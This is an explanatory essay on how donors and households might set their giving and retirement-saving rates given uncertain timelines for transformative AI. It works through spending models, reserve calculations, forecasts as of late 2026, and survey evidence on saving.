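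When the date is uncertain, the donor divides the fund among the possible dates in proportion to their probability. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. Half the fund follows the five-year plan, which gives away 20% of that half each year, and the other half follows the ten-year plan at 10% a year. Together they give away 10% + 5% = 15% of the starting wealth each year for five years, after which the first half is gone. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the second half continues at 5% of the starting wealth a year for another five years. If AI arrives at the five-year mark, the remaining quarter of the fund is wasted.

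For a full probability distribution, the same reasoning gives:

**share of starting wealth given in year T = sum of p(t) / t over every arrival year t from T onwards**

Here p(t) is the probability that AI arrives in year t. Dickens tried two distributions with a seven-year median. Under the log-normal, AI is as likely to arrive before half the median time as after double it. The Pareto has a fatter tail, and Dickens set its minimum at three years, which ruled out earlier arrival. Under both, spending was about 20% of starting wealth a year at first and less later. Spending started higher under the Pareto and then dropped quickly, while under the log-normal it was more spread out.

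The log-normal version starts at 20% a year if there is roughly a two-thirds chance that AI arrives between three and 16 years from now. A donor with that timeline would give away about half of the fund in three years and 79% in seven. The three-year figure is close to the upper end of Manifund's 30–50%, even though Dickens had no view on which grants were best.

Without a final year, the formula gives only 15% a year for the Pareto distribution, because its fat tail leaves a 15% chance that AI takes more than 30 years, and some of the money is saved for that case. Dickens's simulation had to stop at a final year, which cuts off the tail and moves spending earlier. This probably explains the higher figure. The rule is even more sensitive to very early dates. A donor who assumes a constant hazard with a seven-year median has to allow for AI arriving next month, and to spend the money set aside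 for that possibility within the month. Under the rule, the donor would give away 28% of the fund in the first year, about three times as much as under the constant-hazard formula.

Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation, because every year without transformative AI changes the forecast. The rule doesn't account for other donors. Peter McCluskey commented that his giving depended heavily on his expectation that other people would soon give more.

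### Why the answers differ

These are the starting rates for donors with similar timelines. The first three rows are shares of the current fund, and the last is a share of starting wealth:

| Model | Median arrival | Starting rate per year | Investment return | Worth of money after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, 2021 | 10 years | 5% | Chosen by the user | Logarithm of what is left |
| Constant hazard | 7 years | 7.7–10.4% | 5% | None |
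| Cook and Corlouer | 8 years | 25–35% | 20%, falling to 8.5% | None |
| Dickens, 2026 | 7 years | About 20% | None | None |

Disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive explains little of this. Cook (2022) found in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* that a funder divided between a short and a medium timeline would hardly change its spending schedule if its confidence in one of them rose from 40% to 60%.

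The investment return can matter much more. A commenter called it a key omission from the 2026 rule, given how well AI funds had done. Dickens replied that a 5% return was too small to change the answer much, and admitted to not knowing how to include a very large one. The earlier condition for an optimal plan can do it, using the same even odds of five or ten years. If S is now the chance that AI hasn't arrived by year t, the best spending in that year is proportional to (S × growth factor)^(1/η), where η again measures how quickly grants get worse as spending rises. This gives the following starting rates, as a share of the fund:

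| η | No return | 5% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 1.5 | 12.3% | 13.2% | 20.8% |

Dickens was right that a 5% return barely changes the rate. A 50% return greatly lowers it when η is below 1 and greatly raises it when η is above 1, as in the constant-hazard formula. Dickens's split of 15% and then 5% is best when there is no return and η is about 0.63.

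Cook and Corlouer's exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to an η of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence. With an η of 0.75, a 50% return would cut the starting rate in this example from 14% to 8%. Yet in their model, faster growth leads to faster spending, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder who expects to be rich can aim for the steep part of the curve immediately. Their low η explains only part of their high rates. Putting 0.75 into the constant-hazard formula gives 12.2% a year, less than half of what they recommend for a 2030 median. The rest must come from features that the formula lacks, such as the S-shaped curve, the rising price of influence and a timeline in which the yearly chance of AGI increases at first.

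The value of money after transformative AI arrives matters at least as much. Dickens's two versions of the 2021 model give the clearest comparison. The donors went from spending at most 5% a year to sometimes spending everything, only because leftover money stopped counting. Cook has since guessed that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, and therefore favours donating more aggressively. A donor who sees a fair chance of using the money afterwards should choose a lower spending rate than Cook would.

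None of these models can represent MacAskill's view that money will do the most good during the intelligence explosion. The fire alarm comes closest, but Cook and Corlouer assumed that money spent late would buy very little research, because only a few people inside the leading companies would have the information to do it. With their exponent of 0.05, doubling the spending in those final months produces 3.5% more research. If donors could hire AI researchers by the thousand, the exponent might be close to 1, and doubling the spending would nearly double the research. A donor who shared Cook and Corlouer's timeline could then still have good reason to hold most of the fund.

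## How sure a donor must be, and what waiting teaches

A donor who knew that transformative AI would arrive in exactly five years, and that money would be useless afterwards, should spend everything by then. Real donors are only partly confident in any date. The published spending models represent this uncertainty with a probability distribution over arrival dates, but an example with two possible dates shows more clearly how much confidence matters.

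### How much to keep in reserve

Suppose a donor has $100. AI arrives after five years with probability p and otherwise after ten, and money does no good after AI arrives. The good done in any year is the square root of the dollars spent that year, so quadrupling a year's grants only doubles the good done. This corresponds to η = 0.5 in the earlier formulas.

If the donor spends $20 a year for the first five years, the grants do 5 × √20 = 22.4 units of good whether AI arrives early or late. Spending $10 a year for ten years does 15.8 units if AI arrives early and 31.6 if it arrives late, for an average of 15.8 × (2 − p), where p is the probability that it arrives early. Spending faster does more good on average if 2 − p is less than √2, which means p must be above about 0.59. A donor limited to these two plans would need only slightly better than even odds of early arrival to choose the faster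 one.

A mixture does better than either. Let x be the share of the money that the donor keeps for years six to ten, and let G be the multiple by which this reserve grows before the donor spends it. The expected good is then:

**5 × √(20(1 − x)) + (1 − p) × 5 × √(20Gx)**

At the best x, moving another dollar into the reserve gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

**1 / √(1 − x) = (1 − p) × √G / √x**

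Squaring both sides gives x/(1 − x) = (1 − p)²G, and solving for x gives the reserve:

**x = (1 − p)²G / (1 + (1 − p)²G)**

If p is 0.8, the donor should reserve about 4% of the money (0.04/1.04) when the reserve doesn't grow and 29% (0.4/1.4) when it grows tenfold.

| Chance of early arrival | No growth | Doubles | Grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 71% |
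| 65% | 11% | 20% | 55% |
| 80% | 4% | 7% | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | 9% |

The last column is hard to justify for most donors, because G is the growth if AI *hasn't* arrived after five years, which is when AI shares are most likely to disappoint. The earlier table of futures assumed that AI shares would grow only 1.5-fold in that case, and with that figure a donor who is 80% confident should reserve about 6%. To expect tenfold growth, a donor would have to think that AI companies could become far more valuable while AI was still not transformative.

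The size of the reserve also depends on η, which measures how quickly grants get worse as the donor spends more. If η is 1, a donor who is 80% confident should reserve 17%, regardless of growth. If η is 1.5, the donor should reserve 25% without growth but only 14% with tenfold growth, because a smaller reserve can then pay for the later years.

A small donor has no reason to split the money, since their grants don't get worse as they give more. A reserved dollar is worth (1 − p) × G dollars spent now, so they should give everything now if p is above 1 − 1/G, and hold everything otherwise. The threshold is 29% if G is 1.4, roughly what ordinary shares have returned over five years, and 90% if G is 10.

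Here p is the chance that money becomes useless before the donor can spend the reserve. This may be much lower than the chance that AI arrives. If a donor is 80% confident of early arrival but thinks money would stay as useful as before in half of those cases, p is 0.4 rather than 0.8, and the reserve without growth rises from 4% to 26%.

### Spending out too early or holding too long

In this example, without growth, the two possible mistakes are equally bad, although people often assume that one is much worse. Each loses 29% of the good the donor could have done. A donor who spends everything in five years, and then finds that AI is still five years away, has done 22.4 units of good when 31.6 were possible. A donor who spreads the money over ten years and sees AI arrive after five has done 15.8 when 22.4 were possible.

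The two mistakes differ in how the donor can correct them. Nobody can take back a grant, so a donor who is spending too fast can slow down only while some money is left. After that, they need new income. A donor who is holding too much can spend faster at any time until AI arrives. If the donor with the ten-year plan learns at the start of the fifth year that AI will arrive at the end of that year, spending the remaining $60 before then brings the total to 20.4 units and recovers about 70% of the loss.

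A fast spender who learns at the same point that AI is five years further away can do equally well, in proportion, by stretching the last $20 over six years. But the fast spender knows the deadline for changing course, which is the day the last grant goes out, while the holder has to change course before AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. Being able to correct the mistake therefore helps the holder much less than it first seems to, unless there is clear warning before AI arrives and the holder can spend six times the usual amount in a year without the grants getting much worse than the square root implies.

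Governments face a similar choice, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026). The usual argument for acting early is that being unprepared could be disastrous, while preparing too soon only means having useful experts and equipment ahead of time. Sarma and colleagues reply that money spent on preparation cannot be spent on present problems, and that these costs are easy to miss because they are spread out. Taken far enough, the argument would justify any amount of precaution. They recommend actions that are useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

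This favours grants that would still be worthwhile if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Training a biosecurity researcher is still useful if transformative AI takes another 20 years, while an emergency campaign about next year's AI models may have little lasting value. At the same level of confidence in the date, a donor can therefore justify spending faster on grants like the first than on grants like the second.

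A moderate reserve also keeps the loss from overconfidence fairly small. Without growth, a donor who plans as though p were 0.8 when 0.5 would have been right does only about 4% less good than under the best plan, while one who spends everything does 11% less. With tenfold growth, the losses are 10% and 47%. This fits Cook's earlier finding that moderate changes in confidence hardly affect the best spending schedule. Donors make large mistakes mainly when they treat a likely date as certain.

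### When a predicted year passes

A donor whose predicted year ends without transformative AI should remove the probability they had placed on the years that have passed, then scale up the rest to total 100%. The two donors discussed earlier both had a median of 2030, but one put 90% of the probability before 2034 and the other put 30% after 2045. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the first should put 80% on the next three years and be in more of a hurry than before. The second should put 60% on dates after 2045 and slow down.

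This calculation assumes the original timeline is right, but a missed date is evidence against the reasoning behind it. Suppose a donor assigns a 60% probability to a theory in which AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, and 40% to a theory in which the chance is 3%. After two years without transformative AI, the donor's confidence in the fast theory should fall to 44%, and the overall chance of arrival in the next year should fall from 19% to 15%. That change is noticeable but far too small to justify abandoning the fast theory.

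AI's progress during those two years may be much better evidence. The AI Futures Project checks its forecasts by estimating how fast AI has progressed compared with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that some of its members published in April 2025. It then adjusts the later dates. In August 2026 it put the real pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after the start would happen 27 to 34 months after it.

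Donors can do the same on a smaller scale by writing down what they expect to see and how they would change their spending if they saw it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's vague forecast precise enough to be proved wrong, and works out what progress should appear along the way if the forecast is right. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

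Whether the first sign has appeared depends on which tasks count and how reliably AI must complete them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software engineering tasks that take people years, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the tasks would be more like hours or days long. A donor who set "several weeks" as a trigger would need to specify the tasks and the reliability, or the trigger could go off years early.

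More evidence doesn't always make it clearer when transformative AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project expects another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but says it may become less confident if AI starts to look further away, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. If progress is slower than expected, a donor may therefore have to plan for a later date and a wider range of dates, which are both reasons to keep a larger reserve.

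### The value of changing one's mind

Waiting can also teach a donor where to give. In an online discussion about whether to sell AI shares, one donor said they had put much of their wealth into a donor-advised fund and decided within a year that it couldn't support the best opportunities. They expected to change their mind again.

The donor's favourite project is X. A dollar given to X now does as much good as $1.70 given to X in a year, so someone sure to keep supporting X should wait only if they expect a return above 70%. But in a year the donor may have found something much better, so they value $1.40 they could spend on anything as highly as $1.70 they had to spend on X. This lowers the return needed to justify waiting from 70% to 40%.

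The gap between these figures implies that freedom to choose makes next year's dollar about 21% more valuable. A 21% chance of finding something twice as good as X would produce that gain, as would a 5% chance of finding something about five times as good. Neither seems unreasonable in a field as young as AI safety. But the donor who gave the example didn't think this effect outweighed the reasons to give early, and 40% a year is still a very high return.

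Other people in the discussion replied that donors learn mostly by giving. If the first donor had tried to choose a grant instead of waiting, they might have discovered the problem with the fund a year sooner. Grants also pay for work that teaches other people something, especially in new areas that other donors don't yet understand. One suggestion was to list the uncertainties that would most change one's strategy and fund projects that could resolve them. Another was to publish the reasons for each large gift so other donors could learn from them.

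The same invented numbers show how much this reply matters. Suppose a donor has $100 and expects a 50% return. Giving it all to X now does 100 units of good. If the donor holds everything and learns nothing, the $150 does only 88 units. But if giving $10 now teaches the donor what a year of waiting was supposed to teach, that $10 does 10 units and the remaining $90 grows to $135 and does 96, for a total of 106. Holding most of the money is then the best of the three choices, and holding all of it is the worst.

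Waiting in order to learn also has no natural end, because a donor will nearly always know more next year. A donor who waited for this reason alone would wait until it was too late to do anything. The case for waiting depends on whether the donor will learn a particular thing while there is still time for a project to use it. For example, a donor who expects to have four years can't use an answer that takes two years to arrive if the project then takes another three.

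Learning about when transformative AI will arrive is also valuable. In the $100 example with even odds and no growth, the best plan does 25 units of good. A donor who knew the date from the start would do 27 on average, an 8% improvement and the same gain they would get from having 17% more money. No forecaster can give a donor that certainty, but following the forecasts takes very few resources, and a donor can do it while making grants, as long as they keep enough in reserve to act on what they learn.

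### Forecasts in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues found that several kinds of forecast had moved earlier over the previous five years. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from a 2022 survey. On Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Dickens had used a Metaculus forecast of 2043, also from 2020, so it is unclear how far the median moved, though both 2020 figures are later than 2033. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus forecast in February 2026 also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

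Forecasts have moved in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared well-known forecasters and found that most moved their AGI dates later during 2025, including the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030.

Kokotajlo then moved his forecast back to an earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put his median for an automated coder at mid-2028 and moved his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their forecasts mainly because AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than they had expected. Their August update changed the dates only slightly, but they became somewhat more confident because three different methods had given similar results.

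Less than three months later, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

| Forecast | Made | Event | Probability |
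|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, by the site's own definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

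The November change came mostly from one report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and the low end would conflict much less with the August model.

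The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the forecasters want companies to do so. A donor needs a forecast that includes this possibility. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays such AI beyond 2027, the 35–65% falls to 28–52%.

### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI's arrival, because it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues therefore put little trust in specific dates and much more in the general movement towards earlier ones. They cite an older study of 95 AI predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The wording of the question also matters a lot. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines outperforming people at every task.

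Forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked against what happened, and over the last 18 months most predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

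Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

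This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to slower progress. But the misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many have the same cause. Todd explains that forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and it did. If the trend broke next year, the same people could overestimate progress on many questions at once.

Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. This matters to donors because transformative AI is defined by its effects, while most of the forecasts above are about abilities. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. AI can spread much faster than electric motors, but a donor who expects abundance to make money lose its value should still use a later date than one who fears a takeover,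 because a takeover might need only a few very capable systems inside one company.

On these forecasts, a small donor with ordinary investments has a fairly strong case for giving now if AI's arrival would make money useless. Even the Metaculus forecast implies a roughly 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, above the 29% threshold. None of the forecasts comes close to the 90% needed to justify giving now if saved money would grow tenfold. A large donor would have good reason to keep a reserve in either case.

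### One donor's record

Jeff Kaufman, who considered giving faster because of Anthropic's new donors, has published predictions alongside his family's accounts. In 2024 he gave a 10% chance that AI, war or some other major event would make everything "weird in hard to predict ways" by 2026. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he judged that the world had changed appreciably, but not in ways that strongly affected his family's spending.

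The prediction did well, but one result is weak evidence that 10% was the right number. Someone who had said 40% would also have expected a fairly normal 2026, and the outcome favours 10% over 40% by only 1.5 to 1. His predictions about his own plans were less accurate. He expected to replace donations with a lower salary, tried it, and went back to donating because he wanted more control over where the money went. In 2018 he thought he might leave his high-paying technology job for direct work in about 2028, but he left in 2022.

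Kaufman now gives a 55% chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI. He divides this into 10% for disaster, 10% for a future so good that nobody needs his work on preventing pandemics, and 35% for strange futures that are neither. He warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers. The division matters more for his giving than the total. Assuming no growth, the formula would give a reserve of 17% for the two years after 2028 if money became useless in all of these futures, and 39% if it became useless only in the two extreme ones.

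He plans to have given away all the family's savings outside their retirement accounts by 2028, and he expects the family to be giving more than half of its income that year. Future earnings can serve as a reserve for a donor with a salary, provided AI hasn't replaced their job, but a foundation that has spent all its money has nothing more to give.

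## Retirement saving and consumption by households

Kaufman's plan to give away his family's savings by 2028 excludes their retirement accounts. He has good reason to treat the two differently, because a household that saves too little for retirement bears the loss itself, usually when its members are at an age when they can't earn the money back.

Extra wealth also does less for a household than for most causes. Economists often assume that η for personal spending is between 1 and 2. If it is 2, doubling a household's spending cuts the benefit of another dollar by three quarters. Such a household should prefer a certain $50,000 a year to a coin flip between $25,000 and $1 million, even though the coin flip pays ten times as much on average. A small donor should take the coin flip. The tenfold returns that philanthropists argue about therefore matter much less to households, and the chance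 of ending up poor matters much more.

### Two reasons to stop saving

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In October 2026 he told Nicholas Thompson, host of the podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, that he doesn't save for retirement. He still has a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his years at Google, but he stopped paying into it about ten years ago. When Thompson asked whether he put the odds of human extinction by 2036 above 50%, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

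Elon Musk gives the same advice for the opposite reason. Fortune reports that he expects AI and robots to make work optional and money irrelevant within 10 to 20 years.

The two forecasts have about the same effect on how much to save but different effects on what to buy instead. Someone who expects to die should take the big trip now, while someone who expects abundance can take it later, when it will be cheaper. A commenter on *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) makes this point about bucket lists, saying they are worth rushing only if superintelligence would take one of the opportunities away. A household that expects abundance has more reason to spend on things it can't postpone, such as time off while its children are small.

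### When fear of poverty outweighs the rest

Consumption smoothing means moving money from times when a household has plenty to times when it has little, until another dollar would help equally in both. With η at 2 and no investment growth, the household has saved the right amount when:

**1 / (spending now)² = average of 1 / (spending later)²**

Any future in which everyone is dead or rich adds nothing to the average on the right.

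Suppose a couple's life has two equal periods. They have $100,000 a year after tax in the first and $40,000 a year from the state and other sources in the second. Without AI, they should save $30,000 a year and spend $70,000 a year in both periods. If there is a 50% chance that death or abundance makes the savings useless, they should save only $18,000 a year, which would leave them $82,000 a year to spend in the first period and $58,000 in the second.

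But AI could also take away the later income. Social Security, the American state pension, gets most of its money from taxes on wages, and AI that replaced workers would shrink that revenue unless the government taxed something else. The table shows how much the couple should save each year if their later income might be only $10,000:

| Chance that savings are useless | Later income is safe | 25% chance of $10,000* | 50% chance of $10,000* |
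|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $36,000 | $40,000 |
| 25% | $25,000 | $32,000 | $36,000 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $26,000 | $30,000 |
| 75% | $7,000 | $17,000 | $21,000 |
| 90% | $0 | $7,000 | $11,000 |

*In the futures where savings still matter.

If there is a 50% chance that savings will be useless, and otherwise a 50% chance that the couple's income will be very low, they should save $30,000, the same amount as if they had never heard of AI. The overall chance of a very low income is only 25%, but an extra dollar would help so much in that case that it offsets the 50% chance that savings are useless.

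Some people who expect transformative AI soon use a simpler rule and multiply their normal saving by the chance that it won't have arrived by the time they retire. With a 50% chance, this couple would save $15,000, which is a little too low if their later income is safe and half of what they need if it isn't.

How much they need to save also depends on what they invest in. If they held AI shares that tripled in the future where their other income disappears, and kept their value otherwise, they would need to save $24,000 instead of $30,000. The main attraction of these shares for households is that they may rise in value just when wages are lost, but households would lose money if AI fell short of investors' expectations and the shares fell.

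Soares's decision fits this calculation better than it first appears to. With a safe later income, the couple should stop saving once the chance that their savings will be useless reaches 84%. His figure of just over 50% covers ten years, and retirement may be 30 years away. If the risk stayed at 50% a decade, humanity would have a one in eight chance of surviving that long, and the couple should save nothing. The risk might well fall, though, because if people are still alive in 2036, they may have found a way to control AI or agreed not to build it. If the danger ended after the first decade, the couple should save $18,000. Even with 30 years of risk, a one in four chance of a very low income in the futures where humanity survives would justify saving about $9,000.

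### Saving to own a share of AI's income

A household might also save because wealth could determine who gets the income from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, by Caleb Maresca, models this motive and is the source of the 10–16% interest rates mentioned earlier.

Nobody in the model knows when transformative AI will arrive. Maresca assumes it requires several technical breakthroughs, of uncertain number and difficulty. He adjusts the yearly probabilities of arrival to match forecasts from either Metaculus or Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher then at Open Philanthropy. Households update these probabilities each year that transformative AI does not arrive.

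When it does arrive, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and stays there. AI also takes over all human work at once. The total amount of labour stays the same, so somebody still collects the wages of every truck driver and lawyer, but now it is whoever controls the AI doing the job. If everyone else has average wealth, a household's share is:

**AI labour relative to the average = (household's wealth / average wealth)^λ**

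λ (lambda) measures how much wealth matters. If it is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, as though the government had handed out one AI worker for each human it replaced. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. At 2 it gets 21% more, and at 4 it gets 46% more. Maresca uses 1 as the main case and thinks the true value could be much higher.

Before AI arrives, each household saves until:

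**benefit of spending a dollar now = expected benefit of its ordinary return + p × (λ / k) × value of future AI wages**

If a household's AI labour is proportional to its wealth when AI arrives (λ = 1), a household with $200,000 that saves another $2,000 gets 1% more AI labour, permanently. Maresca assumes that the benefit of an extra dollar falls at the same rate as wages grow (η = 1), so every future year's wages would count equally if the household didn't discount the future. It gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, and the weights of 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 99. The AI labour is therefore worth roughly 99 years of wages, and even a small chance that AI arrives next year is a strong reason to save for a larger share of it.

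With λ at 1, households start by saving about 80% of economic output. With λ at 0, they save less than they would if they didn't expect transformative AI, because they expect to be much richer soon and have no reason to compete. For the first 5 to 12 years, they consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital. The growth forecast is the same in both cases, so a household that accepts Maresca's framework can't decide whether to save more or less from AI's arrival date alone. It also has to judge whether AI's income will go to everyone or to people who already own assets.

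Maresca calls the competition a form of prisoner's dilemma. All the households in the model start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so none gains a larger share and all have less to spend in the meantime. Few real households are saving to gain a larger share, so one that starts now could get ahead of the others.

In the model, only productive capital brings a share of AI labour. Bonds don't, so people want to borrow in order to buy capital, and interest rates have to rise until borrowing stops being attractive. These are the rates in the first year:

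| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Most of the increase comes from moving λ from 0 to 1. The Metaculus forecasts put more probability on transformative AI arriving in the next few years, which makes the competition more urgent and raises the one-year rate further. The extra saving makes capital less productive and lowers its ordinary return, which households accept to keep their position relative to other households.

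Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme and expects real households to react much less. The 30-year real rate of 2.75% quoted earlier also suggests that no such race has begun. The model makes the race fiercer than it would be by assuming that every household holds the same expert forecast, that automation happens overnight, and that nobody can build more AI labour afterwards. It also leaves out old age, the need for an emergency fund, and the chance that AI kills everyone, which is the future Soares has in mind. The formula for dividing AI labour is also an assumption, and it depends on owners keeping their property.

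The model is still useful for showing why a short timeline can be a reason to save, but it is less useful to a family with $5,000 in the bank. When λ is high, differences in wealth among poorer households hardly affect their shares, so the family would gain little by giving up its holidays to compete for a larger share.

### What a ten-year break costs

Consider a 35-year-old who normally puts $10,000 into a retirement account at the end of each year and earns 5% a year after inflation. They stop for ten years because they expect transformative AI, but it doesn't arrive, and they start again at 45.

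The ten missing contributions would have grown to about $126,000 by age 45. Over the next 20 years that sum would have grown 2.65-fold, leaving the saver about $334,000 short at 65, in today's money. Someone who never stopped would have $664,000. The break covers a third of the working years from 35 to 65 but reduces the final amount by half, because the early contributions have the longest time to grow. To catch up, the saver would have to save about $20,100 a year from 45 onwards, about twice as much as before.

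In *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, Tiarsmith (2026) responds to Soares by noting that the average American retiree receives $2,095 a month from Social Security. If the saver withdraws 4% of the account each year in retirement, stopping saving for ten years cuts their total monthly income from about $4,310 to $3,200, which is a serious loss but not destitution. Someone who never saves again after 35 has to live on the $2,095 and whatever they had saved by then.

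Tiarsmith also mentions the employer's match. If the employer would have added 50 cents to each dollar, the loss at 65 rises to about $501,000.

Someone who doesn't save the $100,000 can spend it before retirement. If a dollar is worth the same to them before and after retirement, saving is better as long as there is at least a 30% chance of being able to use the $334,000, or 20% with the match. Under a constant hazard with a seven-year median, there is only a 5% chance that AI hasn't arrived after 30 years, which is too low to justify saving by itself. Without the match, the saver would also need to think there is at least a one in four chance that money stays as useful as before once AI has arrived.

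A shorter break is much cheaper. Skipping two contributions at 35 would leave the saver with about $80,000 less at 65 and lower their retirement income by 6%. Another commenter on Annapurna's question argues that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them. That is true, but with a loss of this size it isn't much of an objection to pausing for those two years. The danger is that the saver extends the pause to ten years because each new forecast puts the decisive date a little later.

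### The case for carrying on

Some people save but avoid retirement accounts because they want to be able to use the money sooner. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2024) says he thinks this is often a mistake in the United States. His reasons are that even optimists and pessimists about AI have a large enough chance of wanting money at retirement to plan for it, and that the accounts are less restrictive than they sound.

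Early withdrawals usually carry a 10% penalty as well as income tax. But a worker who contributes $10,000, receives a $5,000 match and withdraws it all early still has $13,500 after the penalty and before income tax, provided they have stayed in the job long enough to keep the match. Means tests for government benefits also generally exclude retirement accounts, which would help someone who had lost their job to AI.

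The economist Allison Schrager responded to Musk in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Schrager expects that if AI resembles railways or electricity, markets will rise, but not enough to make up for how little Americans save. American growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929, despite those inventions. If AI disappoints, shares could fall for years while the government struggles to pay for pensions. If AI cures cancer, people will live longer and need more years of income, and human carers may become more expensive because machines can't replace them.

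The point about carers is a good one, since old age could be expensive for a household even if most other things are cheap. But Schrager's best-case scenario is much milder than Musk's. Schrager accepts that saving would be pointless if AI killed everyone, but considers this too unlikely to affect anyone's plans. Soares puts the probability above 50%, so nearly all of their disagreement is about that number, and Schrager's column doesn't argue for a low one.

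### How households are responding

There is little evidence on whether AI is already changing household saving, and most of it concerns jobs. Economists would expect workers who fear losing their income to save more while they still have it, as precautionary saving. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler looked for this in the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026) and found the opposite. They analysed the answers of employed respondents to a survey of about 1,300 American household heads from December 2024 and another from December 2025.

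Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after adjusting for income, recent saving and many other characteristics. Some of them may already have been short of money. In the 2025 survey, being able to afford less than a year earlier had about twice the effect of worrying about AI, and workers with both problems were the most likely to expect to save less. Only about 10% of respondents in 2025 feared for their own job, so the results for smaller groups, such as older workers who had never used AI, are based on very few people.

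Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, in *Threats of AI?*, found the reverse in Luxembourg. Workers who thought technology threatened their jobs paid more into voluntary pension plans, and people who typically have less secure jobs accounted for most of the effect. To test whether the worry itself was the cause, they used instrumental variables, a method based on differences in worry that should have no other connection to saving. They also measured pension contributions, which are better evidence than the American workers' expectations about next year. Both results may be right, since workers can respond to a threat by saving more only if they have money left at the end of the month.

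Other surveys record how people feel about retirement. *Just a few years into working* (Fore, 2026) reports that 51% of Generation Z, the youngest workers, fear AI will reduce their retirement savings, according to a survey for the financial company TIAA. *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds* (Cohen, 2026) reports that nearly half of Americans doubt they will ever fully retire, and that younger people are especially worried about AI taking jobs. Neither finding shows whether anyone has changed how much they save.

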